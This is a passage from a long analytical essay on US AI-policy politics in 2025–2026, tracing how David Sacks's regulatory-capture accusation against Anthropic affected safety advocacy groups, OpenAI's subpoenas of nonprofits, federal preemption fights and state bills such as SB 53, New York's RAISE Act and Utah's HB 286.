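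Sacks then restated his charge, writing that the real issue was that Anthropic wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" and other rules through Democratic states such as California. He no longer mentioned startups. Sacks may have had other state bills in mind, but the one Anthropic had conspicuously supported was SB 53, and it is hard to see what is "woke" about its safety frameworks and incident reports. His reply to Hoffman was weak on the merits but probably effective politically, because it shifted attention from Anthropic's lobbying to the party affiliation of its friends. The exchange showed safety groups with Republican allies that accepting a Democratic donor's help was likely to strain those relationships.

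### Wiener's defense and the trap it exposed

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had more reason than Hoffman to answer. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* had described the company's endorsement of the bill as a big win for him at a time when large business and technology groups still opposed it. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, reported in *A deal not worth making* that Wiener defended Anthropic after the accusation. Sacks retorted that this showed "how closely they're working together to impose the Left's vision of AI regulation".

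Transformer's summary doesn't quote Wiener, so it is unclear whether he was defending Anthropic or a law he had written. Sacks's retort works equally well in either case. He had alleged an alliance between Anthropic and the people behind state AI laws, so if one of those people defends Anthropic, the defense can be used as evidence of the alliance.

Wiener's defense of Anthropic is weak evidence of a hidden alliance, because a legislator who was merely grateful for an endorsement might be almost as likely to offer one as an ally would. Suppose, for illustration, that Wiener had a 95 percent chance of speaking up if he and Anthropic had been coordinating, and an 80 percent chance if they hadn't. His speaking up should then raise the odds of coordination by a factor of only about 1.2. Sacks could also have read guilt into the opposite behavior, taking silence as embarrassment or criticism of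 Anthropic as an attempt to hide the alliance.

Sacks was right that Wiener and Anthropic had worked together, but legislators ordinarily work with supporters of their bills. His accusation needed stronger evidence, such as proof that the two had concealed their cooperation or that Anthropic was directing Wiener. The "Left's vision" is also an odd description of a bill that passed the legislature with a bipartisan vote, as Wiener's office noted in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*.

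A critic could cite Wiener's own account of how he took up AI safety. In a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he said that a few years earlier people he respected, including AI lab employees and startup founders, had asked him to talk about the subject. He then went to a series of dinners and salons. People in the industry therefore did help to interest him in the issue. But he didn't say which labs they came from, and the startup founders belonged to the group that Sacks said the laws would hurt.

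Wiener's defense of Anthropic was weak evidence for the accusation, but it could still persuade people, because few who saw the exchange on X would have asked how likely he was to defend the company anyway. An ally who wanted to help Anthropic without strengthening the accusation needed a different argument, and the obvious choice was one that didn't mention the company's character.

### Defending the law instead

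Before Sacks posted anything, a press release from Wiener's office had presented SB 53 as carrying out the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom convened. Supporters could use that argument to defend the law without mentioning Anthropic. Clark's reply to Sacks was partly a defense of the law, but it could not be only that because he was Anthropic's head of policy.

Mowshowitz made the fullest argument about who was behind the bills, though it didn't flatter Anthropic. He said the company had nothing to do with their origin. It had mostly been "deeply disappointing" to people trying to pass bills, especially in the states, and he said it would oppose the vast majority of state AI proposals if anyone asked. He also denied that there was an unusual "frenzy". He argued that legislatures propose many bills about any important new technology, some of them terrible, and that companies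 spend a lot of thankless effort stopping the worst.

This argument is the best answer to Sacks's second sentence because it doesn't require anyone to like Anthropic. An advocate who says "they were never much help to us" is hard to portray as the company's agent. But the argument is limited, because a company can disappoint campaigners on five bills and still do a great deal for the sixth. Mowshowitz is also not neutral. He accused Sacks of lying and vouched warmly for Clark in the same post, so a reader looking for signs of an alliance would have found some there.

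He also advised his readers not to let Sacks provoke them. He wrote that polls showed almost no partisan split on AI, and that Sacks was trying to create one to win over the rest of his party. If that was right, a loud defense of Anthropic by groups associated with effective altruism would have helped Sacks more than it hurt him.

### What the advocacy groups were saying

The reports on the quarrel by Axios, Nolan, Albergotti and 404 Media quote no reply to Sacks from Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Any of them may have replied elsewhere, or replied to these journalists without being quoted.

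Some of these groups had other things to talk about. Americans for Responsible Innovation was celebrating the Senate's passage of the GAIN AI Act as part of a defense bill. The act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American firms before selling them to countries of concern, and the group called it a win for competitiveness and security. Encode was in a public fight with OpenAI.

That fight had begun in August, while the legislature was still debating SB 53. Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from converting to a for-profit company, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from groups that had criticized the conversion. Encode received one subpoena, and a sheriff's deputy delivered another to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said little until Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want it to become a story about Encode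 and OpenAI. On 10 October he published a thread on X accusing OpenAI of intimidation. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he was also prompted by a LinkedIn post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin recalled that OpenAI had urged Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. He thought this could have exempted the largest developers from key requirements.

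Calvin's thread, Encode's most visible public statement of the month, came out four days before Sacks's post, so it can't have been a way of avoiding the subject of Anthropic.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the company's nine requests to Encode, which thezvi transcribes in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned contacts with Musk, or with Meta and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. One was for all of Encode's funding sources, with amounts and dates. Another was for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI, including any coordination with Musk. None of the requests mentioned Anthropic. In August, OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind a sponsor of SB 53, and in October Sacks said Anthropic was principally responsible for such laws. *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI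 regulation advocates with subpoenas*, from The Decoder, says Encode helped draft the bill. Neither OpenAI nor Sacks started from the possibility that Encode had wanted it for its own reasons.

Kwon denied that the subpoenas were about regulation. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon found it strange for a safety group to side with Musk and said its funding was not fully disclosed. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with "third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He described subpoenas as a routine part of litigation, and the word "all" as standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

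OpenAI had some right to look for evidence that Musk was funding its critics, because it had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. Critics objected to how much it asked for and from whom. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring alongside several of the groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already disclosed funding information. He also said that other subpoenaed groups, including The Midas Project, had filed no brief. The subpoenaed groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon answered that those campaigns had backed Musk's position and raised the same questions about money.

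The journalist Timothy Lee, who has covered such cases for twenty years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might plausibly have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, without planning to harass anyone. That is the most charitable explanation available, but it is harder to accept because Kwon defended the requests when he could have blamed the lawyers.

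*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that by 20 October at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI. Encode, which has three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have told them "man I wish". When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. In August, a judge had said the court was reconsidering its decision to allow part of OpenAI's evidence-gathering after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain.

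The Future of Life Institute was also on the list. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, confirmed that it had received a subpoena on 2 October and that its president, Max Tegmark, had received one personally in August. Aguirre called the subpoenas "quite broad" and said the institute remained focused on its mission. Transformer reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called them an attempt to bully nonprofit critics. These were defenses of the right to advocate, and they didn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

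They also won support from people who would not have signed a statement praising Anthropic or the safety movement. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz describes as no friend to safety advocates, told Kwon that the published requests contradicted Kwon's explanation. Inside OpenAI, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by speaking up. He added that his views on SB 53 were a separate matter. The position was easy to share because objecting to the subpoenas did not require Achiam to decide whether Encode was right about the law, or Howard to decide whether it was right about AI.

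Encode faced a problem similar to Wiener's. It told OpenAI that it would hand over no documents, since Musk did not fund it. Advocates have good reasons to resist demands for a full list of donors and private conversations, especially conversations with whistleblowers, but resistance looks like concealment to someone who already suspects a hidden backer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary accuses the groups of ducking and dodging the question of who funds them. She wanted to know whether their backers held equity in competitors worth billions of dollars, which is a wider question than whether Musk had funded them. Her question is also close to Sacks's charge, because in both a rival company profits from the advocates' work.

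A group can answer O'Leary's question by publishing its donors and their holdings, but it is harder to rebut the suspicion that it serves a competitor by agreeing with it. In October 2025, Encode and The Midas Project had to find lawyers and deny a specific, checkable false claim that Musk paid them. Whatever they thought of Sacks, they had good reason to spend the month showing that they weren't a front for anyone, and vouching for a frontier lab would not have helped.

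### The Pentagon dispute as a second test

In 2026 the government went beyond criticizing Anthropic and acted against it. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down early in the year over how the military could use the company's AI in classified settings. Public spats and lawsuits followed. The government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step Axios calls unprecedented. It usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries. It also made new deals with other frontier AI companies. At one point the White House considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems.

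In October both Amodei and Sacks had cited Anthropic's government work as reassurance, but within months it offered little. The Pentagon dispute was over the terms on which the military could use an Anthropic product, whereas Sacks's allegation had concerned state AI laws and harm to startups. Someone could therefore side with Anthropic against the Pentagon and still believe that it wanted to capture its regulators.

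In October, Anthropic's supporters could mainly defend its good character or the bill it favored. After the supply chain label, outsiders could also defend the principle that the government shouldn't use a security designation to punish a domestic company for refusing its terms. People who think Anthropic is reckless could hold that view, and so could its competitors, who might be labeled next. The government can reasonably reply that it may choose its suppliers, and that a supplier that wants a say in how the military uses its product could be a real operational risk. But that is a better reason for the Pentagon to sign with another company than to use a label meant for adversaries.

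Two safety groups could therefore back Anthropic in this dispute for quite different reasons, one to support the company and the other to defend a principle. One way to tell them apart is to replace the company named in a statement with another and ask whether the speaker would still stand by it. Hoffman's praise in October fails this test because he was distinguishing good labs from bad ones. Calvin's complaint about the subpoenas passes, since it would apply equally if Anthropic had sent a deputy to his door to collect his emails about SB 53. A safety group that objected to the supply chain label because any lab should be free to refuse a contract would also be defending a principle. If it objected because Anthropic in particular deserves trust, it would be defending the company, and Sacks could fairly cite it.

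Even a clear statement of principle from a safety group would not show that the group had much effect. Axios attributes the government's difficulty in shutting Anthropic out to the arrival of Mythos, a powerful new model. Agencies began testing it, along with other companies' most advanced cyber models, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. At the start of May, Anthropic and the Pentagon were still fighting in court.

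## Whether advocates stressed independence or changed their message

Sacks's post caused a safety group to distance itself from Anthropic only if the group changed its behavior afterward and would not have done so without the post. Groups that had never taken lab money could do little to distance themselves further. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in the AI industry, has operated without corporate funding since mid-2022. If it had restated that policy the day after Sacks's post, the restatement would not have been evidence that the post had an effect.

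### Rules about lab money

Encode has a "strict policy" against funding from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which the former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023, takes no money from for-profit corporations and lists "avoiding regulatory capture" among its ten principles. Both statements are undated and come from the groups' websites as they stood in 2026, so they don't show whether the funding rules or ARI's principle came before or after Sacks's accusation. Encode also had a more pressing reason than the accusation to advertise its funding rules in autumn 2025, because OpenAI's subpoena had demanded a list of its funders.

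The rules have gaps that could raise suspicion. Encode accepts donations from rank-and-file employees at all the frontier companies, including Anthropic, and says these employees want their own industry regulated. ARI received a $3 million grant over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets much of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

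A group that refuses corporate money, including Anthropic's, can therefore still rely on a donor who gains when Anthropic does. Rules against corporate money were never designed to exclude such indirect interests. OpenAI's lawyer had asked about this kind of connection. It doesn't show that Moskovitz tells anyone what to say, and ARI states that it runs fully independently of its donors.

### The preemption deal

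In the same weeks, safety advocates were arguing about whether to bargain with Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and much of the AI industry, who still wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Two writers favored bargaining, though it could also make advocates look compromised.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a draft bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. The bill would require the developers that spend the most on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used chatbots would have to publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from passing new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection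 would still apply, and the bill's own disclosure rules would remain in force after the three years.

Backing the bill would probably have caused a quarrel between safety groups and child-safety groups, even though Ball's text includes no request that safety groups abandon anyone. The ban on state mental-health rules for AI developers would have affected chatbot laws that child-safety groups cared about.

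Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued for a larger trade in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. Ball's disclosure rules mostly repeated SB 53, and Leicht doubted that safety groups would risk their alliances for so little. He wanted to add something like light-touch testing before release. He started by predicting that voters would come to care about AI mainly through jobs and children. Unions and child-safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium because it threatened laws that each of them cared about, but they had no such reason to spend effort on bioweapons. If safety advocates tried to attach clauses to other people's bills, he argued, those clauses would be dropped first when negotiations got difficult.

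Leicht thought political money would make this worse. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. He imagined it phoning congressional offices and reading out a list of groups to avoid. Child-safety groups might then notice that their meetings went better without AI safety advocates. He concluded that it was better to settle before the midterm elections, and to start quietly. Groups with weaker ties to the coalition could open talks, while the others voiced "mild alibi reservations" and let Congress know they wouldn't fight.

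Shakeel Hashim called this a terrible idea in Transformer. He considered the super PAC threat overstated, because there was little evidence that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future hoped to copy, had swung elections. He also doubted that a deal could get enough votes, since preemption had failed to get 50 in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time, and each exemption added to win Democrats would lose Republicans. Worst of all, he argued, a deal would vindicate critics who portrayed safety advocates as conniving and "in bed with industry", and groups that betrayed their partners would struggle to find new ones. He preferred a deal that secured federal frontier rules in exchange for preempting only state laws on frontier safety, leaving the allies' laws untouched.

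Hashim and Sacks had different companies in mind, although Hashim's phrase sounds like an answer to Sacks, whose accusation he reported further down the same issue. Sacks portrayed safety advocates as partners of Anthropic, which wanted state laws. Hashim feared that they would become partners of the companies and investors who wanted those laws gone, which was roughly Sacks's own side. The accusation may have made Hashim's warning more vivid to his readers, but it didn't start the argument. Ball had published his draft before Sacks's post, and Leicht's article mentions neither Sacks nor Anthropic.

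Both writers cared about reputation but disagreed about how attempting a deal would affect it. Leicht thought even a failed attempt would help dispel the belief that safety advocates support any regulation they are offered, while Hashim thought an attempt would confirm a worse belief. Hashim's point seems stronger on this question, because a plan that relies on alibis is hard to defend if it leaks.

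### How the forecasts fared

Leicht was largely right about what voters would notice. By spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on AI data centers. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, populist anger about AI was not quite working out as traditional safety advocates had hoped.

Leicht was less successful in predicting what the coalition could achieve, at least in the states. Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices, a requirement California had cut from SB 53. Encode, which helped pass the Illinois law, calls it the strongest of its kind in the country. In fairness, Leicht was writing about Congress. Leading the Future also behaved differently from the super PAC he had imagined. In November, he wrote in *The Night Before Preemption* that he found it puzzling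 that the group had opened by attacking Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, since the attack gave Bores free national coverage.

Hashim's vote count is weaker evidence than it looks. The moratorium offered its opponents nothing in return, so its failure is a poor guide to how they would have treated a bill that gave them federal rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, provides better support for his view. It wrote in late 2025 that a deal broadly acceptable to industry and the other interest groups might not be feasible, and that the most likely outcome was nothing at all.

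The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically override state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, and that the major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan. These laws tend to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. This pattern supports Leicht's belief in a trade, but it also supports patience, because each new state law makes the industry more eager to settle.

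The federal proposals of 2026 gave safety advocates little reason to regret waiting. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a safety commentator's response to a White House proposal that year, welcomed several parts of the proposal but refused to support it because it would override the most important state laws and replace them with "essentially nothing". LawAI thought GAAIA, a more serious draft federal bill, should not pass as written, but would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, which is close to what Hashim had proposed.

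In June 2026 negotiators tried a different trade, this time with the child-safety half of the coalition. According to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*, Senator Blackburn's office was negotiating a package that would pair preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. Frontier safety was not among the benefits her office listed. Child-safety groups could now have left AI safety advocates for a deal, as Leicht's critics had feared AI safety advocates would do to them. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws. They may simply have wanted to keep their own state laws, but they would have had even less reason to hesitate if their AI safety allies had already left them for a deal the previous autumn.

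### What the groups said before and after

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was already attacking the technology industry before the accusation, so later attacks would not be clear evidence that the accusation had frightened it. During the 2025 moratorium fight, ARI quoted Carson calling preemption "a giveaway to Big Tech" and comparing it to a decade of inaction on social media. MacKenzie reported in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* that ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen had gathered more than 25,000 petitions against the moratorium in two weeks.

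Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) used much the same language after October. In late 2025 it promoted a letter in which faith leaders warned against leaving AI to "large tech actors". In 2026, ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* quoted Carson saying that Democratic voters wanted their party to stand up to the tech industry, and he listed children, workers and data centers as their concerns. The group's response to the White House proposal, *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, predicted "open season on the American public". Data centers were a newer theme, but by then they were drawing protests of their own.

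The clearest development in ARI's message was a comparison with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, told a Senate committee in March that preempting state AI laws without a federal framework would repeat the mistake of Section 230. In exchange for preemption, he asked for liability standards that agencies could adjust to the level of risk, markets for independent audits, and compulsory insurance. He spoke of families and teenagers and didn't mention extinction or loss of control. The hearing was about Section 230, so the omission is weak evidence of a retreat from catastrophic risk.

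Carson also named Claude, alongside ChatGPT, as a product whose maker should not get immunity for what it generates. The choice of example suggests that Carson was not trying to protect Anthropic, though the brief mention doesn't suggest an effort to disown the company either.

Encode had child-safety partners well before October, too. In May 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) announced that it had joined Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance to lead 77 organizations against the moratorium. During that fight, Common Sense Media also signed a letter with Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that asked senators to "protect our families" and mentioned children and creators. A 2026 letter to the Senate had many of the same signatories. ARI led it with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, and this made the letter's conservative support more prominent.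 But conservatives had been important to the coalition since the moratorium fight, so Sacks's accusation isn't needed to explain the choice of partner.

Encode warned on its home page in 2026 of AI that enables bioweapons, hurts children, erodes liberty or escapes human control. Its choice to list bioweapons first suggests that it was not trying to avoid charges of fear-mongering. Encode also calls itself "pro-human pro-AI", which could be an answer to people who call safety advocates enemies of technology, though nothing ties the slogan to the accusation. Its largest change of message came years earlier. Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020 to campaign on harms such as the use of algorithms in criminal justice, and turned towards catastrophic risk after ChatGPT came out.

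No change at ARI or Encode can be traced to Sacks's accusation. Both groups were already criticizing big technology companies, talking about children and allying with conservatives before he made it, and their later additions have more obvious causes.

The Center for AI Safety has a more complicated record because it helped create a new advocacy group, Humans First. Joe Allen, a writer and editor on Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, told Transformer that he began talking to the center's leaders about a popular movement of that name in summer 2025. Two of the center's staff incorporated what became the group in January 2026. It launched in March with a left wing and a right wing, then relaunched in April as a purely conservative organization chaired by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize Trump's rally on 6 January 2021.

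The search for conservative messengers therefore began before the accusation, but the relaunch came after months of attacks on safety groups' funding and politics. Critics called Humans First a front for effective altruists, and Transformer concluded that such criticism seemed to have played a significant role in the relaunch. Kremer gave a practical reason in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), saying that the left and the right use different words and work in different ways. Both explanations could be true, because a conservative activist has trouble winning her audience's trust if she shares an organization with progressives, and critics who point to the progressives make it harder.

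These attacks resembled Krishnan's complaint about safety groups' ideology and funders more than Sacks's complaint about a company. They involved Anthropic indirectly, through Moskovitz's investment in it and its association with effective altruism. Kremer responded by asserting her independence, saying that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that she didn't know who he was, and that she was "not for sale". But she later acknowledged that the group had not repaid a loan from the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between late 2022 and early 2024.

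One critic quoted by the Washington Examiner complained that Humans First had only changed "the wrapper on a product". In May 2026 the group organized a letter from more than 60 Trump allies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter called for mandatory testing of powerful AI models and government approval before their release, neither of which SB 53 requires. Any pressure from critics changed who delivered the message far more than it softened the demands.

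### Conservatives who distrusted every lab

These allies had come to AI safety for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic. Woolf described those reasons in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, which Transformer published about ten days after Sacks's post. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, learned of the proposed moratorium after her legislature had finished its session. The moratorium would have undone a new law protecting children, and she would have had to wait two years to respond. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and sixteen other governors objected that it would take away states' power to protect their citizens.

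Others had religious reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, described a belief among evangelicals that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Allen called it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind and warned parents against handing their children's minds to "tech oligarchs".

None of these objections requires anyone to trust a lab's warnings. Several apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, since both are trying to build machines that surpass people. In December, Bannon told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Americans detest the "broligarchs" and that this unites the populist left and right. Roger McNamee, an investor and longtime critic of the industry, made a fear-mongering charge that covers every lab. He told Woolf that companies talk about AI ending the world because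 they need to raise trillions of dollars and must make the technology sound revolutionary.

Safety groups that wanted these allies already had a reason to avoid associating too closely with Anthropic, and the accusation added a partisan one. Populists who disliked Anthropic for being a large technology company could now also dislike it for being left-wing. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that by late October a conservative organization had labeled Anthropic "the wokest AI company".

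But Sacks was a poor messenger to this audience. Woolf notes that Sacks had clashed with Trump's base over immigration, and The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* reports that his work on preemption drew objections from Governor Ron DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley. More importantly, people who distrust the whole industry can accept his accusation without accepting his conclusion. If Anthropic is cynically exploiting fear, a populist may want stricter rules for every AI company, including Anthropic, even if a free-market conservative may want the state to stay out. This is an inference from what Woolf's subjects say about the industry, since his article doesn't mention Anthropic, but it fits the May 2026 letter in which Bannon and his co-signers asked for far more regulation than Anthropic had supported in California.

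### How one advocate deals with companies

In late May 2026 Revanur described her approach in an interview with Qureshi for the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Most of what she said about companies concerned OpenAI. After the subpoena fight, she had issued a statement calling some of OpenAI's suspicions reasonable and the company's success critical to American dominance. Qureshi thought the statement read like appeasement. Revanur replied that she had wanted the public to know about the intimidation, but that Encode would encounter OpenAI's lobbyists in every state capital where it worked and needed to be able to talk to them.

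She thinks OpenAI's later support for the Illinois audit bill partly vindicates her. She credits much of that support to OpenAI's employees and the public mood, and some to groups that had acted as "good faith critics". Her claim about the critics is modest but hard to test, because OpenAI might have backed the bill under the same public pressure without them.

Revanur seems to judge Encode's independence more by what it refuses to support than by whom it meets. When a partner asks Encode to back a child-safety bill, Encode's general counsel checks the bill for threats to free speech. She also said allies who believe you aren't "a sellout" will call to ask about a clause they dislike before they object to it. If she is right, the coalition can tolerate a member that talks to companies, as long as its partners trust that member to tell them what it wants. The secrecy in Leicht's plan would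 have been so risky because it could have damaged that trust.

Qureshi asked Revanur how the new money in AI politics affected Encode, mentioning both Leading the Future and a rival, Anthropic-backed super PAC. Revanur answered at length about Leading the Future and didn't mention Anthropic. She may have been avoiding an awkward subject, but Leading the Future was also the natural one to discuss, because it was the larger spender and had attacked Bores, whose bill Encode had supported.

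In a more revealing answer, Revanur described an "incredibly effective" method in which Encode finds something that a couple of labs already do voluntarily and works out how to make it law for the whole industry. Someone alleging regulatory capture would cite this, because any advantage that SB 53 gave Anthropic arose in the same way. But her reason for the method was that a practice some companies already follow is easier to get through a legislature, as she had learned from the fate of SB 1047, and had nothing to do with helping any lab. Seven months after Sacks's post, she was still recommending the method openly and showed no sign of worrying about how it might look.

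## Whether closeness to Anthropic cost safety bills support

An accusation can hurt a bill even if the groups backing the bill carry on as before, because legislators cast the votes. Closeness to Anthropic hurt a bill if opponents used it against the bill, legislators cited it, and the bill then lost votes, sponsors or provisions it would otherwise have kept. The last condition is needed because a bill that lost support or provisions after October 2025 may have done so for other reasons.

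This test will miss some damage. A legislator who quietly declines to sponsor a bill leaves no record, and politicians don't always give their real reasons. But if the accusation had changed many votes, somebody would probably have repeated it in a hearing, a letter or a press release.

### Preemption and the executive order

The accusation nearly became official policy on 19 November 2025, when the White House circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes a passage from the draft that blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The passage didn't name Anthropic, but it closely followed the wording of Sacks's post five weeks earlier.

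Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were also trying to put preemption into the annual defense bill to head off regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium that summer, and Quartz partly credited it with the defeat. The company spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

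Legislators who fought the preemption provision talked about companies other than Anthropic. Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to colleagues that Big Tech was trying to "undermine states' rights", and listed children, workers, the electricity grid and the planet as at risk (Office of Sen. Ed Markey, 2025). Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the provision "a terrible provision". On 2 December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

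The coalition kept its members while the accusation was fresh and Sacks was leading the other side. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* described child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the Republican party, AI safety advocates and the left as still united. This is good evidence that Anthropic's position did the coalition little harm, though harm was easier to avoid in this fight because most of the big companies wanted preemption. Opponents could campaign against Big Tech without mentioning that one frontier lab had been on their side. Americans for Responsible Innovation did so when it celebrated preemption's defeat. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credited parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, but no AI company.

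After the defeat, the White House revived the order, and Trump signed it on 11 December. The final text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not contain the phrase about regulatory capture or mention California. It includes Sacks's concern for startups, in a complaint that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder "particularly for start-ups", but not his claim about who was behind the laws. The lawyers may have cut that claim because a theory about a state law's supporters would do little to help a lawsuit against the law.

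The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks and the president's science adviser were to draft a federal law preempting conflicting state laws, except for child safety protections. That exemption applied only to the proposed federal law and did not stop the administration from suing over a child safety law or lobbying against one.

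### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act lost provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with its authors, PYMNTS reported. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article sharply critical of Sacks, the original bill was stricter and the changes brought it closer to SB 53. The article describes no role for Anthropic in the negotiations.

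New York's amendments weakened the bill, but they count against the idea that closeness to Anthropic was a liability. Hochul pushed for a bill that resembled the state law Anthropic had conspicuously endorsed, and she probably wouldn't have done so if she had thought Anthropic's approval made a bill less acceptable. Sacks even praised her for this, citing her as a governor who was trying to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

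Other laws were weakened with no obvious connection to Anthropic. In 2026, Colorado weakened its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems under pressure from its Democratic governor, Jared Polis (Fortune, 2026).

### Republican bills and the White House

If the accusation caused any bill to fail, it was most likely Utah's HB 286. Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced it in January 2026 and modeled it on SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold. He added a requirement to publish a child-protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

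White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source told Axios that one official had said Fiefia could do nothing to make him happy. On 12 February the administration sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that went against the administration's AI agenda, and gave no other reason. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, later moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

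Utah's legislative leaders explained their doubts to Deseret News (2026) without citing Anthropic. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, objected to regulating "the underlying technology" and thought it better to protect children where consumers use AI. Stuart Adams, the Senate president, worried that a patchwork of state rules could threaten national security. Mike Schultz, the House speaker, preferred another of Fiefia's bills, on chatbots. House leaders had canceled a floor vote earlier in February over unresolved questions, so the memo may not have been the bill's only problem. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo, telling Axios it had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

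Fiefia did mention Anthropic, but as a warning. He pointed out that suspected Chinese government operators had used Claude to attack 30 organizations.

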